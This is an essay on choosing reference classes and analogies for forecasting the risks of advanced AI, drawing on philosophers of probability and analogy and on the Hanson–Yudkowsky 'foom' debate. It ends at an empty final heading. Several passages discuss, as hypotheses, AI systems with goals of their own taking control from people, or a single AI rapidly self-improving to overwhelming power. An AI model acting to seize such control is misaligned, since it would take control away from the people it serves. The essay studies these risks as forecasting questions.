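# Which features must a precedent share with advanced AI to count as evidence about it?

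## What is a reference class, and why is it hard to choose one for AI?

People who estimate how dangerous advanced AI could become often argue from history. By advanced AI they usually mean systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work. Nobody has a record of how societies fare over decades alongside such systems, so forecasters look for similar cases in the past. Some look at the spread of modern humans, after which every other human species died out. Others look at electricity, which reshaped nearly every industry but left people in charge. Each of these is a precedent, a single past case offered as evidence about advanced AI. Forecasters who start from the spread of modern humans will end up far more worried than those who start from electricity.

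Forecasters also use this method outside AI. They gather a set of past cases, called the reference class, that are similar enough to the new one for their outcomes to be evidence about it. They then calculate the base rate, which is the share of those cases in which the outcome of interest occurred.

In a 2023 podcast interview quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman explained the method with a story about a textbook. Some fifty years earlier, he was writing a high-school textbook on judgement and decision making with a group at the Hebrew University. The work was going well. Kahneman asked everyone to write down, independently, when they would hand the completed book to the Ministry of Education, and every answer was between one and a half and two and a half years. He then asked a member of the group who was an expert on curricula how other groups at the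 same stage had fared. The expert said that about 40% had never finished. He could think of none that had finished in less than seven or eight years, and few had kept going for more than ten. When Kahneman asked how their own group compared with the others, the expert said it was slightly below average.

The forecasts on the slips of paper took the inside view, which works from the details of the case at hand, such as the team, the outline and the progress so far. The expert's recollection gave an outside view, a forecast from the record of similar cases. Kahneman was struck that one person could hold both, since the expert had handed in an optimistic slip like everyone else. He came to regard the 40% chance of failure as the correct answer, and thought it idiotic that he had not acted on it.

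Kahneman thought the right class for the textbook was fairly obvious, though, because other groups had set out to do the same thing and an expert remembered what became of them. He granted that a film's success is harder to forecast. The class could be the director's earlier films or other films of the same genre, and he saw no single answer. He advised looking at several classes and thinking harder if they disagree, and he expected the Oxford planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg would say the same.

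### The reference class problem

*The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem* (Buchholz, 2023) retells a standard illustration of such disagreement from the philosopher of science Wesley Salmon. William Smith, a 40-year-old American man who smokes heavily, wants to know whether he will be alive in 15 years. The share of 40-year-old American men who live another 15 years differs from the share of heavy smokers who do. Both statistics can be accurate, and Smith belongs to both classes and to indefinitely many others. He can't determine from the statistics alone which figure applies to him. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

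An outcome can be almost certain in a reference class and almost unheard of in a smaller class within it. Salmon's *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation* (1989) gives a medical example. Most people with a streptococcus infection recover quickly on penicillin, so a patient named John Jones who takes the drug for such an infection will very probably recover quickly. But if Jones has a penicillin-resistant strain, a quick recovery is improbable. The original statistic is still true, but this further fact places him in a smaller class with a very different recovery rate. A reassuring base rate for new technologies, or an alarming one for encounters between species, could likewise be reversed by a further fact about AI.

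The problem first arose for people who think of probability as frequency. On that view, the probability of drawing a red ball from an urn is the share of red balls in an endless run of draws, and a single draw has no probability. John Venn in the nineteenth century and Hans Reichenbach in the twentieth handled single events by placing each one in a class and assigning it the outcome's frequency in that class, so they needed a rule for choosing the class.

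Reichenbach's rule was to take the narrowest class for which one can compile reliable statistics. But Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, pointed out that narrowing a class tends to make its statistics less reliable. Suppose, with invented figures, that a study followed 10,000 American men from the age of 40 and that 90% of them were alive 15 years later. The typical chance error in that figure is about 0.3 percentage points. Suppose also that only 25 of the men shared Smith's smoking habit, occupation and blood pressure, and that 20 of those survived. The 80% survival rate is for people much more like Smith, but its typical error is 8 percentage points, so the shortfall from 90% could easily be due to chance. Reichenbach knew that his rule did not settle this trade-off. He held that practical considerations often settle the choice, and that talk of the probability of a single event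 is, strictly, a fiction.

Reference classes cannot always be ranked from widest to narrowest. In *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, the philosopher Paul Thorn asks whether Flint, a neighbour's dachshund, will live at least twelve years. In his example, 60% of small-breed dogs and 40% of boarhounds live that long. A dachshund is both, and there are no figures for dachshunds. Neither class contains the other, so neither is narrower. Reichenbach advised forming no judgement in such cases. Thorn thinks one may reasonably say that the chance is between 40% and 60%, which seems right, though most forecasters hope for a single number. Counting the properties that define each class does not show which is narrower either. Men who weigh more than 80 kilograms and men with dark hair are each one property away from men in general, but that is no reason to call the two classes equally narrow.

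A reference class that is too narrow can't help predict how long Flint will live. The narrowest class that includes Flint contains only Flint. The frequency of long-lived dogs in that class is either 0 or 1, and nobody can know which until Flint dies or turns twelve.

A criminal case in the United States shows how tempting it can be to use a reference class of one. In 1991 Charles Shonubi arrived at John F. Kennedy Airport in New York carrying 427.7 grams of heroin, and the evidence at trial showed that he had made at least seven earlier smuggling trips. His sentence depended on the total amount over all eight. The court first multiplied the last load by eight, treating Shonubi as the only member of the class. That judgement did not stand because it lacked what the law called specific evidence. Buchholz recounts that the analysis then turned to 117 Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport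 between Shonubi's first and last known trips. Critics asked why the class should not be all smugglers at the airport, or Nigerian smugglers at any airport. Shonubi also worked as a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, and using toll collectors as the class would have given a very different estimate.

Almost everyone would throw out the toll collectors, and Salmon's rule explains why. He proposed choosing the broadest homogeneous class. The idea rests on statistical relevance. Take a class A and an outcome B. A further property C is statistically relevant to B within A when

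P(B given A and C) ≠ P(B given A),

that is, when the members of A that have C show the outcome at a different rate from A as a whole. A class is homogeneous when no property of this kind remains to split it by. The forecaster should therefore divide a class by every relevant property and by no other. For Smith that means starting from a broad class of people, splitting it by age, sex, smoking and anything else that changes survival, and stopping before eye colour or the number on his car's licence plate. The ban on irrelevant splits has a practical reason, because each one throws away cases and buys nothing with them.

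When judging homogeneity, a forecaster may divide a class only by properties they can recognise without knowing how the case turned out. This condition matters a great deal for historical comparisons, because without it anyone can construct any base rate. Thorn gives the example of a class made up of Flint and all the dachshunds that died before the age of twelve. The class is narrow, it includes Flint, and almost none of its members lived to twelve. But it is worthless as evidence because the other dogs were chosen by when they died.

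Salmon thought this rule left some ambiguity. One event can belong to two equally broad homogeneous classes with different frequencies. In his example of draws from an urn, red comes up a quarter of the time in one class and three quarters of the time in the other. The more common difficulty is ignorance. Before anyone knew why some infections resisted penicillin, doctors could suspect that a hidden property divided their patients but had no way to tell them apart by it. Salmon called such a class epistemically homogeneous, meaning that it looks uniform only because nobody yet knows how to split it.

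The philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem remains even if probabilities are not frequencies. A proposition can fall under many descriptions, and its probability can change with the description. He finds versions of the problem in the classical interpretation, which counts equally possible cases; the logical interpretation, which measures how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis; the propensity interpretation, which concerns the tendency of a physical set-up; and the subjectivist interpretation, which concerns degrees of belief. Salmon thought that people who treat probability as a degree of belief face no special difficulty about single events, because one can have a degree of belief about anything. If Hájek is right, a forecaster who calls a 10% chance of AI catastrophe a personal judgement still faces the question of what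 that judgement treats AI as a case of.

### The classes people propose for AI

Forecasters have put advanced AI into at least six kinds of reference class. Some treat it as a more capable species, and ask what became of Neanderthals and the great apes once modern humans arrived. Others compare it to conquerors, such as the small Spanish forces that brought down the Aztec and Inca empires. A third class is corporations and states, which already act on a scale no individual can match and sometimes pursue ends that few of their members would choose. Economists tend to prefer general technologies such as steam power, electricity and computers, which spread through the whole economy over decades. Another class is dangerous inventions, most often nuclear weapons, which people built knowingly and have so far survived. Some forecasters prefer to extrapolate from present AI systems, whose behaviour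 researchers can observe directly, rather than from history.

Most of these comparisons concern either extinction or loss of control, in which the weaker party can no longer steer its own future. Neither has ever happened to humanity as a whole, so the base rate, strictly counted, is zero in every class on the list. This offers little reassurance, because if humanity had gone extinct in some earlier episode, nobody would be here to record it.

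Salmon remarked that a forecaster has trouble choosing the class but not the outcome, because the question being asked fixes the outcome. That is true of drawing from an urn, but with AI the outcome in question has never occurred, so in practice forecasters count the nearest outcomes that have, such as a species dying out, an empire losing its sovereignty, or a public failing to rein in an industry. Two people can agree on every case in the class and still report different base rates, because one may judge that a public in that position has lost control and the other that it has only lost a dispute with a lobby.

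Conquests are a flawed reference class because a failed invasion doesn't count as a conquest, so the base rate for somebody losing control is 100% by definition. To learn anything from conquerors, a forecaster would have to start with all encounters between a stronger and a weaker society, including those in which the weaker one held out or the stronger one withdrew.

Having few precedents makes the problem worse. If an invented list of five precedents includes two that ended in loss of control, the base rate is 40%. Adding three inventions that people kept under control lowers it to 25%, while removing one harmless case from the original five as too unlike AI raises it to 50%. Neither change requires learning anything new about AI. An actuary can find out whether smoking matters to William Smith by comparing large numbers of smokers with large numbers of other people. A forecaster with five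 precedents cannot run the same comparison for each feature of AI, and so cannot tell by counting which splits Salmon's rule requires. Statistical tools do better where data are plentiful. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that they can efficiently minimise the problem over many simultaneous predictions but cannot solve it for an individual case, and the arrival of advanced AI is an individual case.

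The second half of Kahneman's advice applies here. Because the classes disagree, we have to think more, specifically about features. Perhaps conquest is a better guide than electricity because conquerors have goals. Perhaps electricity is the better guide because AI, like a power grid, stops working when people stop maintaining it. Both arguments use a similarity criterion, a rule about which features a precedent must share with AI to be included in the class or given more weight. The features that come up most often are agency, a gap in capability, ease of copying, speed and dependence on human cooperation. Which of these, if any, should determine whether a precedent is included?

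## When does a shared feature make a past case evidence about a new one?

People who use a precedent to forecast the effects of AI are arguing by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the usual form of such arguments. One case, the source, resembles another, the target, in certain known ways. The source also has a further feature, so the target probably has that feature or something like it. When people argue from the Spanish conquests to AI, the conquests are the source, AI is the target, and the further feature is that the weaker side lost control.

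In 1785, the philosopher Thomas Reid argued from shared features that it was reasonable to suppose there might be life on other planets. Like Earth, they orbit the Sun, receive its light and turn on their axes, and several have moons. These similarities are real, but few people would now put much weight on the moons, and it is harder to say why.

Counting similarities and differences is a poor way to judge whether a past case is evidence about a new one, because some similarities are irrelevant. John Stuart Mill held that every resemblance makes the conclusion somewhat more probable, unless we know the resemblance to be irrelevant. Without that condition, his idea becomes a simple rule that support rises with the number of similarities and falls with the number of differences. The philosopher Peter Achinstein showed how badly this rule fails by comparing swans with line segments. Having the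 same colour, as a relation between swans, has the same logic as having the same length, as a relation between line segments. For example, everything has the same colour as itself, and if one swan matches a second and the second matches a third, then the first matches the third. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but we should not conclude from the shared logic that lines of the same length do too.

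The number of shared features also depends on how many someone chooses to list. Reid could have added that Earth and Mars both have poles and an equator, but that would not have strengthened the case for life on Mars. Someone who thinks AI resembles electricity can likewise keep adding similarities, such as that both need power stations and that a few large firms sold both. A shared feature should count only if it bears on the outcome, much as Salmon wanted forecasters to divide a reference class only by relevant properties. Theories of analogy differ mainly over what "bearing on the outcome" means.

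### Surface, structural and causal similarity

In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse argued that shared features support an inference from one case to another only if they are causally related, in the first case, to the feature being inferred. She distinguished similarities between two cases from relations among the features of a single case. Earth and Mars are similar in having moons, but this supports an argument for life on Mars only if having a moon helps Earth to support life. Hesse also required that there be no strong reason to deny that the same kind of cause could work in the new case, and that the new case not be known to lack anything essential to that cause.

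In a passage quoted in Norton's *Analogy* (2011), Hesse asks whether the presence of people on Earth is a reason to expect people on the Moon. The argument is strong if the features that Earth and the Moon share helped to cause people to exist on Earth, and weak or invalid if the features peculiar to the Moon tend to prevent people from living there. The Moon is rocky and about as far from the Sun as Earth is, but it has no air to breathe, which outweighs any number of similarities.

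The causal requirement may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its ability to melt metals. Pointed metal objects attracted the fluid, so Franklin proposed that they would also attract lightning. He knew of no causal connection between the twelve properties and this one, but he was right. He then called for an experiment to test the idea. An analogy without a known cause can be good enough for choosing what to test. Forecasters who use precedents to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe cannot run such a test, so they need a stronger analogy.

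A difference between two cases can also be essential for one conclusion and harmless for another. Physicists once treated heat as a fluid, which helped them develop the theory of how heat spreads. Hesse thought the comparison became unacceptable when they found that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved, because engines turn some of it into work. Yet the comparison is still a fair guide to which way heat will flow. Similarly, nuclear weapons might be a good precedent for whether rival governments can agree to restrict a dangerous technology, but a useless one for whether a technology could pursue goals of its own.

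Psychologists have approached analogy differently, asking which similarities people notice and use. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, describes analogy as a kind of similarity in which the same system of relations holds among different things. Electric current and water in a pipe are a standard example. The pressure difference along a pipe equals the flow rate times a constant, and the voltage difference along a wire equals the current times the wire's resistance. A wire looks almost nothing like a pipe of water, but the two systems are structurally similar because their parts stand in the same relations to each other. Surface similarity consists of shared properties that anyone can notice without knowing how either system works.

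The psychologist Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory holds that people draw an analogy by matching the relations in two cases, and that they prefer relations that form a larger system, such as a chain of causes, to isolated ones. But they have to think of the earlier case first, and surface similarity strongly affects which case they recall. In one experiment that Gentner describes, participants read scenarios modelled on the plots of popular films they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*, and had to produce a persuasive analogy. The film was used by 70% of them when the scenario also resembled it on the surface, but by only 30% when it did not. This is a reason to be careful with the first precedent for AI that comes to mind. Earlier computer technologies come to mind easily because AI also runs on computers, but that shared feature may have little to do with how dangerous AI is. Gentner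 adds that surface and structural similarity often occur together in ordinary life, and that experts get better at recalling cases that share only structure.

A difference between two cases can strengthen an argument from analogy when it removes an obstacle. Computer models of structure-mapping score an analogy by how well the two systems of relations line up, so their scores are not enough to decide which analogies deserve belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the search for life on Mars. Microbes found in frozen Antarctic lakes give some reason to think that simple organisms could have lived on Mars. Antarctica is more like Mars today, which is also frozen, than Mars 3.5 billion years ago, which was warmer. But cold makes life harder, so if microbes can survive in Antarctica, the case for life is stronger for the warmer, ancient Mars.

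A good structural match may therefore not show whether the shared relations produced the outcome, which matters most. A colony that outgrows its founding country and an AI system that outgrows its developers match in structure, since each was made by the party it outgrows. But colonists may rebel over taxes or land, and unless something in an AI system has the same effect as those motives, the match is no reason to expect a revolt. The two cases have causal similarity only if the mechanism that produced the outcome in the first is present in the second. Gentner's account is consistent with this, since it treats the inferences people draw from an analogy as candidates that they must still check against the facts of the new case.

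### Are there rules for analogy?

The philosopher Paul Bartha has turned these ideas into two tests. The first, prior association, requires a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the feature to be inferred. The second, potential for generalisation, requires that there be no strong reason to think that this connection could not hold in the target. The connection can be causal, a statistical correlation, as in Franklin's case, or a mathematical proof.

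Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, shows how the tests work on a problem in geometry. Among rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. One might guess that among boxes with the same total edge length, the cube has the largest volume. Bartha begins with the proof for rectangles. If the sides are x and y, a fixed perimeter means that x + y = c for some constant c, so the area is x(c − x). The derivative, c − 2x, is zero when x = c/2, so y = c/2 too and the rectangle is a square. The proof uses a formula for area, a formula for perimeter, the assumption that the perimeter is fixed, and a rule for finding the maximum of a function. Boxes have a counterpart to each of these. The volume is xyz, the fixed edge length means that x + y + z = c, and a similar rule works for functions of two variables. So the guess passes the tests, and it is also true,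 with the maximum at x = y = z = c/3. The difference between flat rectangles and solid boxes matters only where the proof depends on it.

Bartha asks which features are critical, meaning essential to the connection between the past case's features and its outcome. At least one critical feature must be known to hold in the new case, and none may be known to be absent. Many can be unknown, so the test is fairly easy to pass. Passing shows only that the conclusion is a serious possibility that deserves investigation, not how probable it is. The conquest comparison might pass as a reason to take loss of control seriously, and the electricity comparison might pass as a reason to think that people will stay in charge.

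The philosopher of science John Norton thinks the search for general tests is a mistake. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, he points out that some of the best-known failed analogies in science had a causal link of the kind Hesse wanted. Sound waves travel through air and water waves through water, so nineteenth-century physicists inferred that light waves must also travel through something, which they called the ether. The medium is part of the cause of a sound wave, but the ether did not exist. Philosophers can add conditions to exclude such cases, but Norton thinks they will always have to leave some of the judgement to intuition.

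Norton argues instead that each good analogy rests on a particular fact covering both cases, which he calls the fact of analogy. In 1610 Galileo saw through his telescope bright points appear on the dark part of the Moon, ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, and later merge with it. On Earth, the rising Sun likewise lights up mountain peaks before it reaches the plains. Galileo inferred that the Moon has mountains, and calculated that the highest rise about four miles. For Norton, the fact of analogy here is that straight rays of sunlight make the shadows on both bodies. Given this fact, Galileo hardly needed the resemblance to Earth. He could as well have described how the tip of a person's nose lights up first when they turn towards a lantern in a dark room.

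On this view, people find out how good an analogy is by investigating the fact behind it. In Norton's clearest example, from engineering, a hot gas flowing through a tube loses momentum to the walls through friction and also loses heat to them. Friction is much easier to measure, so engineers use it to work out the heat loss with the equation f/8 = St, where f measures the friction and St, the Stanton number, measures the rate of heat transfer. They learned how far to trust the analogy by measuring both quantities, not by weighing similarities against differences. The equation is roughly right for gases in turbulent flow, but it fails for liquids in turbulent flow and for all fluids in smooth flow.

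Bartha accepts that there is no universal logic of analogy and thinks Norton's account fits cases like Galileo's well. But he objects that the covering fact is often what people are trying to discover. For example, someone can guess that the cube has the largest volume long before they know the general theorem that covers both squares and cubes. The San people of southern Africa use certain motifs to represent religious ideas and hallucinations. Archaeologists have used this to interpret similar motifs painted by the San's ancestors, and even motifs at least 20,000 years old in European caves, though no established law of human behaviour covers all three groups. Bartha argues that if Norton were right, these arguments would have no support.

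Forecasters of AI are closer to the archaeologists' position than to Galileo's. If a much more capable party with its own goals always ended up in control, that fact would cover both conquerors and AI and nearly settle the question, but forecasters disagree about whether it is true. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky could not even agree on what sort of fact to look for. It seems reasonable to use Bartha's tests to decide whether a precedent is worth considering, and to accept Norton's warning that the argument will stay weak until somebody investigates the cause.

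### The extrapolator's circle

Anyone investigating the cause faces a problem that the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*. Scientists use rats to test whether chemicals cause cancer because it would be wrong to test them on people. To know that rats are a suitable substitute, they have to know that a chemical works the same way in people. But if they knew how it worked in people, they would not need the rats. Similarly, anyone who knew that the mechanism behind a conquest would operate in advanced AI would already know most of what they hoped to learn from the conquest.

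In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Trott objects to avoiding the circle by assuming that a result carries over unless there is reason to think otherwise. Trott's objection is that this makes it easiest to extrapolate where people know least, because they have had no chance to find the differences. The assumption is also of little help when two precedents disagree. Gold, Manley and Ames (1992), in *Extrapolation of Carcinogenicity Between Species*, found that a chemical that causes cancer in one rodent species also does so in a second about 75% of the time. Aflatoxins, poisons made by moulds that grow on food crops, caused cancer in rats, but scientists did not find the same effect in mice. The base rate is useful, but they still had to decide which animal was the better guide to people.

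Steel's solution, comparative process tracing, is to compare only some stages of the process. Researchers first work out the chain of steps that leads from the cause to the outcome in the animal. They then identify the stages at which the animal and the human are most likely to differ in a way that would change the result, and study those stages in both. They can do this without knowing whether the chain ends in cancer in people.

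According to AOP-Wiki, a database of the ways chemicals cause harm, the chain for aflatoxin B1 begins when the liver converts the poison into a reactive form, which then binds to DNA. The cell may fail to repair the damage properly, and the resulting mutations can lead to liver cancer. Steel expected the important differences to lie in metabolism, because how a body processes a compound often decides whether it causes cancer. According to a passage Trott quotes from the book, mice, rats and humans handled aflatoxins similarly in the first phase of metabolism, though mice did so faster. In the second phase, mice detoxified the poison extremely effectively, while rats and humans did not. Someone who had compared only the first phase might have expected mice to be the most vulnerable.

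Researchers also studied later steps in the causal chain. In rats the altered poison bound to DNA at the base guanine, and the cells then had unusually many mutations in which an adenine–thymine pair replaced a guanine–cytosine pair. The same mutations appeared in human cells in the laboratory, but also in bacteria, so they are weaker evidence for choosing the rat in particular than the second phase of metabolism is. Steel concluded that the rat was a better model than the mouse. Separately, studies of human populations linked aflatoxin exposure to a higher risk of cancer, and IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, included *Aflatoxins* (2012) in its review of human carcinogens.

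Comparing a late stage can save a lot of work. If any difference at the second or third step would show up at the fourth, researchers can compare the fourth step alone, and a match there shows that the earlier steps are similar enough. This inference depends on the assumption that nothing important could differ without showing up. In *Comparative process tracing*, the philosopher Federica Russo (2009) raises the related worry that several different mechanisms can produce the same pattern of results, so matching results do not show that the mechanism is the same.

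The method also requires scientists to understand the causal chain in the source case well, which is far easier with rats than with empires, because no historian can rerun the conquest of Mexico with one step removed. Still, it gives researchers questions they can start to answer. Nobody can yet observe whether advanced AI will take control from people, but researchers can check whether AI systems pursue goals over many steps, how cheaply operators can copy them, and what they need from people to keep running. Whether those are the right stages to check depends on what caused the outcome in the precedent.

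### A test for precedents

These theories suggest a test for forecasters. A shared feature counts in favour of a comparison if it helped to cause the outcome in the precedent. A difference counts against the comparison if it would block that cause in the new case, but a difference that removes an obstacle makes the outcome more likely. Forecasters can ignore features that do none of these things, however striking they are.

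One of Steel's examples shows how to apply it. Trott quotes his summary of the anthropologist James Scott's account of a village in Malaysia, where a government irrigation project let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first nearly everyone gained, including the poor villagers who lived by working in other people's fields. But farmers now had to harvest the first crop quickly to plant the second, and landowners found it better to rent combine harvesters than to hire labourers, so the poor earned less. The landowners also had less reason to keep up the feasts, harvest bonuses and lenient tenancies that had secured them workers.

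Suppose a government plans the same project for a second village and wants to know whether the poor will lose out there too. The two villages have the same religion, grow the same variety of rice and lie beside a river, but these similarities matter only if they contributed to the loss in the first village. Irrigation would also allow a second crop in the new village, and the landowners there are free to choose between machines and labourers. These similarities do matter, because both helped to cause the loss in the first village.

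Suppose that the second village grows its rice on steep, narrow terraces that a combine harvester cannot enter. This difference blocks the chain where machines replace workers, and it matters more than all the similarities together. The government can see it by looking at the fields, without knowing what will happen to wages. If the only obstacle were that nobody nearby rents out harvesters, it would matter much less, because somebody would probably start renting them out once the landowners wanted them. So a forecaster should also ask how long a difference is likely to last and who would gain by removing it.

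Irrigation gave the labourers more work through a second harvest but also took work away through the machines. Russo explains that Steel's reasoning from an animal to people assumes that the mechanisms in the animal do not work against each other like this. Where they do, removing one can reverse the outcome. Blocking the harmful chain on the terraces would probably leave the poor better off than before.

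All of this assumes Scott's explanation is correct. If wages in the first village had instead fallen because migrants arrived looking for work, the terraces would be no protection, and the government would need to find out whether migrants were likely to come to the second village too.

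## Must a precedent share AI's underlying causes?

AI forecasters disagree about why past upheavals happened, and some think they can forecast from the pattern of those upheavals without knowing their causes. In 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this at length on the blog Overcoming Bias. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, later published their posts as the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI system improving itself very quickly.

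Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and both expected it to have an enormous impact. They disagreed most about whether a single AI program could go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

### Hanson's growth series

Hanson set out his pattern in *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article published in IEEE Spectrum in June 2008. In the roughly two million years that people lived by hunting and gathering, their numbers rose from about 10,000 to about 4 million, doubling roughly every quarter of a million years. After farming began, about 10,000 years ago, the farming population doubled about every 900 years. After the Industrial Revolution, world output doubled about every 15 years. Farming made growth about 250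 times faster, and industry made it about 60 times faster again. Each change took less time than the previous economy took to double.

Hanson forecast from this that another jump could lie ahead, probably brought on by machine intelligence, and that it would speed growth up by a similar factor. He expected the world economy to double every week to every month. His own factors imply slower growth, since dividing the 15-year doubling time by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months. He estimated the date by counting doublings. The hunting economy doubled nine times and the farming economy seven times, while the industrial economy had already doubled ten times, so the next jump seemed overdue. He also considered an earlier era, in which animal brains doubled in size 16 times before humans appeared. That number gave him a date of about 2075, though he called this part of the series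 very speculative.

He picked machine intelligence as the cause because about two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly on wages, so an innovation that replaced human labour, or greatly improved it, could change the growth rate of the whole economy. Even a spectacular improvement in one small sector, such as mining or transport, has little effect on the economy as a whole.

Hanson also used history to consider whether people would stay in charge. In a November 2008 post, he wrote that our form of life seems to have eliminated every rival form on Earth, while the gap between winners and losers was much smaller for farming and industry. He thought the gap had shrunk mainly because information had come to leak more easily between competitors. If that trend continues, a single AI project is unlikely to leave everyone else behind.

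### Patterns and the causes beneath them

Yudkowsky objected that the outside view works only when the cases are very alike. The best evidence for the outside view comes from tasks that people repeat. In a study he describes in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), people who wrote detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while others who simply named a date expected to finish about four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, as they said they had with similar work in the past. These students should have trusted their record and ignored their plans, because whatever delayed them last time was still there.

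Yudkowsky had made the objection in June 2008 in *The Outside View's Domain*. The dialogue starts with Plato arguing that sleeping and waking come from each other, so life and death must too, and our souls therefore survive death. Another character, Phaecrinon, objects that death and sleep are different. Plato accuses him of taking the inside view, like a software manager who insists that his project is special because he has better programmers. Phaecrinon replies that Kahneman could forecast how long his textbook would take from how long other textbooks took, because they run into the same sorts of delay, but nobody would forecast a textbook from their Christmas shopping. He also asks why life should be like sleep rather than like a candle, which burns out and does not relight itself the next day.

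Yudkowsky gives Plato some good replies. Plato points out that Phaecrinon knows textbooks take longer than shopping only because people have already written textbooks. Someone about to write the first textbook might have expected it to go more smoothly than shopping, since a writer does not have to deal with crowded shops. Plato also has the last word, saying that two people who both reason about internal causes may find it easier to argue with each other but could end up agreeing on something foolish.

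The two men had already disagreed about this on an email list. Hanson's message *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005) quotes Yudkowsky as saying there is no outside view of when AI will arrive, because an outside view needs data that are nearly independent and identically distributed, like repeated draws from one barrel. Hanson suggested collecting cases in which someone had predicted an event unlike anything before it, and counting how often the event happened. Yudkowsky asked why the class should not instead be predictions by people whose names end in N. He thought anyone who builds a class after forming an opinion will build one that supports it. Hanson answered that the inside view is so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement.

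In a November 2008 post, "The Weak Inside View", Yudkowsky gave a general rule for spotting bad comparisons, which was to distrust any forecast that involves "generalizing a level N feature across a shift in level N − 1 causes." Level N is the pattern the forecaster sees, and level N − 1 is whatever produces it. His example was Moore's Law, the steady exponential growth of computing power. He was willing to let people extend the trend to 2015, because the same sort of engineers would still be designing the chips. But he objected to extending it for sixty years, past the arrival of superintelligent machines, because much faster minds would then be doing the engineers' work.

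Yudkowsky claimed only that computing ought to progress faster with faster-thinking engineers than with human ones, and said he would be indignant if it progressed more slowly. He did not claim that engineers who thought a million times faster would cut the doubling time for computing power from 18 months to about 47 seconds. That figure is not believable, because it assumes that only the engineers' thinking speed sets the pace, and factories would not speed up just because the designers did.

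Yudkowsky thought that when people understand every part of something precisely, as with a moon rocket, they can calculate how it will behave before building it. When they face a familiar kind of task with many unforeseeable delays, they should rely on the record of similar tasks. When something is new and its causes have changed, they can only try to picture the causes at work and should draw rough conclusions only where the support is lopsided. He called this last kind of reasoning the weak inside view. He asked Hanson why the earlier jumps in growth had happened, why they resembled one another, and whether the same causes were still operating.

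### Hammers, hemlock and a ten-foot pin

Hanson replied the next day in *Abstraction, Not Analogy*. He didn't accept that some features of a thing are deep and others are on the surface. People reason with abstractions, he wrote, which neglect some details to emphasise others. We need a hammer's length, head mass and recoil to work out how much energy it delivers, but its texture and colours to decide whether it would look good on a wall. A mask with similar texture and colours is a good guide to how the hammer would look there, but no guide to how hard the hammer is to carry around. So whether a similarity is superficial depends on what we want to know.

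This is close to the principle that a shared feature counts only if it bears on the outcome. It leaves open how anyone knows which abstraction suits the arrival of machine intelligence. Hanson answered that we should use abstractions with a good track record. He claimed that research on innovation and economic growth supplied suitable ones, and that in those terms the arrivals of humans, farming and industry were similar in the ways that mattered. In a comment on Yudkowsky's next post, he said Yudkowsky was describing a sudden speed-up in the growth of a mostly autonomous system whose capacity depends mainly on what it knows. He said economists had studied such systems for decades, and thousands of researchers had vetted their abstractions by trying them on many cases.

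In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, posted a day after Hanson's post, Yudkowsky argued that people who use an abstraction are grouping certain things together to make predictions about them. Someone who uses the word "singularity" for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI has therefore assumed most of the conclusion before giving any evidence.

Yudkowsky distinguished two ways of drawing such a boundary. We might see that hemlock has killed other people and predict that it will kill Socrates if he drinks it. Or we might know enough about his biochemistry to predict that a chemical in the hemlock will disrupt the junctions between his nerves and muscles, even if we have never seen this happen. Only the second kind of prediction would help with a creature that nobody had ever poisoned.

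Hanson had said that the burden of carrying a hammer in a tool kit depends on its volume and mass. Yudkowsky pointed out that shape matters too, because a thin pin ten feet long has little volume but is very awkward to carry. We notice this by picturing someone trying to fit the pin into the kit. He concluded that people rely on causal reasoning to choose an abstraction, even if they then use it for an outside view.

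The pin shows why wide testing isn't enough reason to trust an abstraction. A rule based on volume and mass would work for hammers, pliers and screwdrivers, and a thousand more tests on ordinary tools would make us more confident in it without revealing what it leaves out. Growth economists have tested their ideas on human economies, in which workers take about two decades to raise and train and all think at roughly the same speed. Their abstractions could be excellent for those economies and still leave out whatever matters most when the workers are machines.

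Hanson based part of his case for a jump in growth on how machine workers would differ from human ones. He argued that firms could make them much faster than anyone can raise and educate a child, and that the cost of computing was already falling much faster than the economy was growing. This is causal reasoning about something outside the historical record. He used the growth series to estimate roughly how big the jump might be, but his confidence that machine intelligence could bring one came largely from the causal reasoning.

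Hanson could have made the stronger reply that his series already spans changes in causes. Farming and industry raised output by very different means, yet both brought a large and abrupt jump in growth. This pattern would be impressive across twenty jumps, but without the more speculative early ones there are only two, and one sped up growth four times as much as the other. Yudkowsky could also answer that hunters, farmers and factory workers all had human brains, so the cause he cared about never changed within the human part of the series. Whether the causes changed depends on which level of cause we look at, and we can't determine from the data which level to choose.

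### Who can tell which causes matter?

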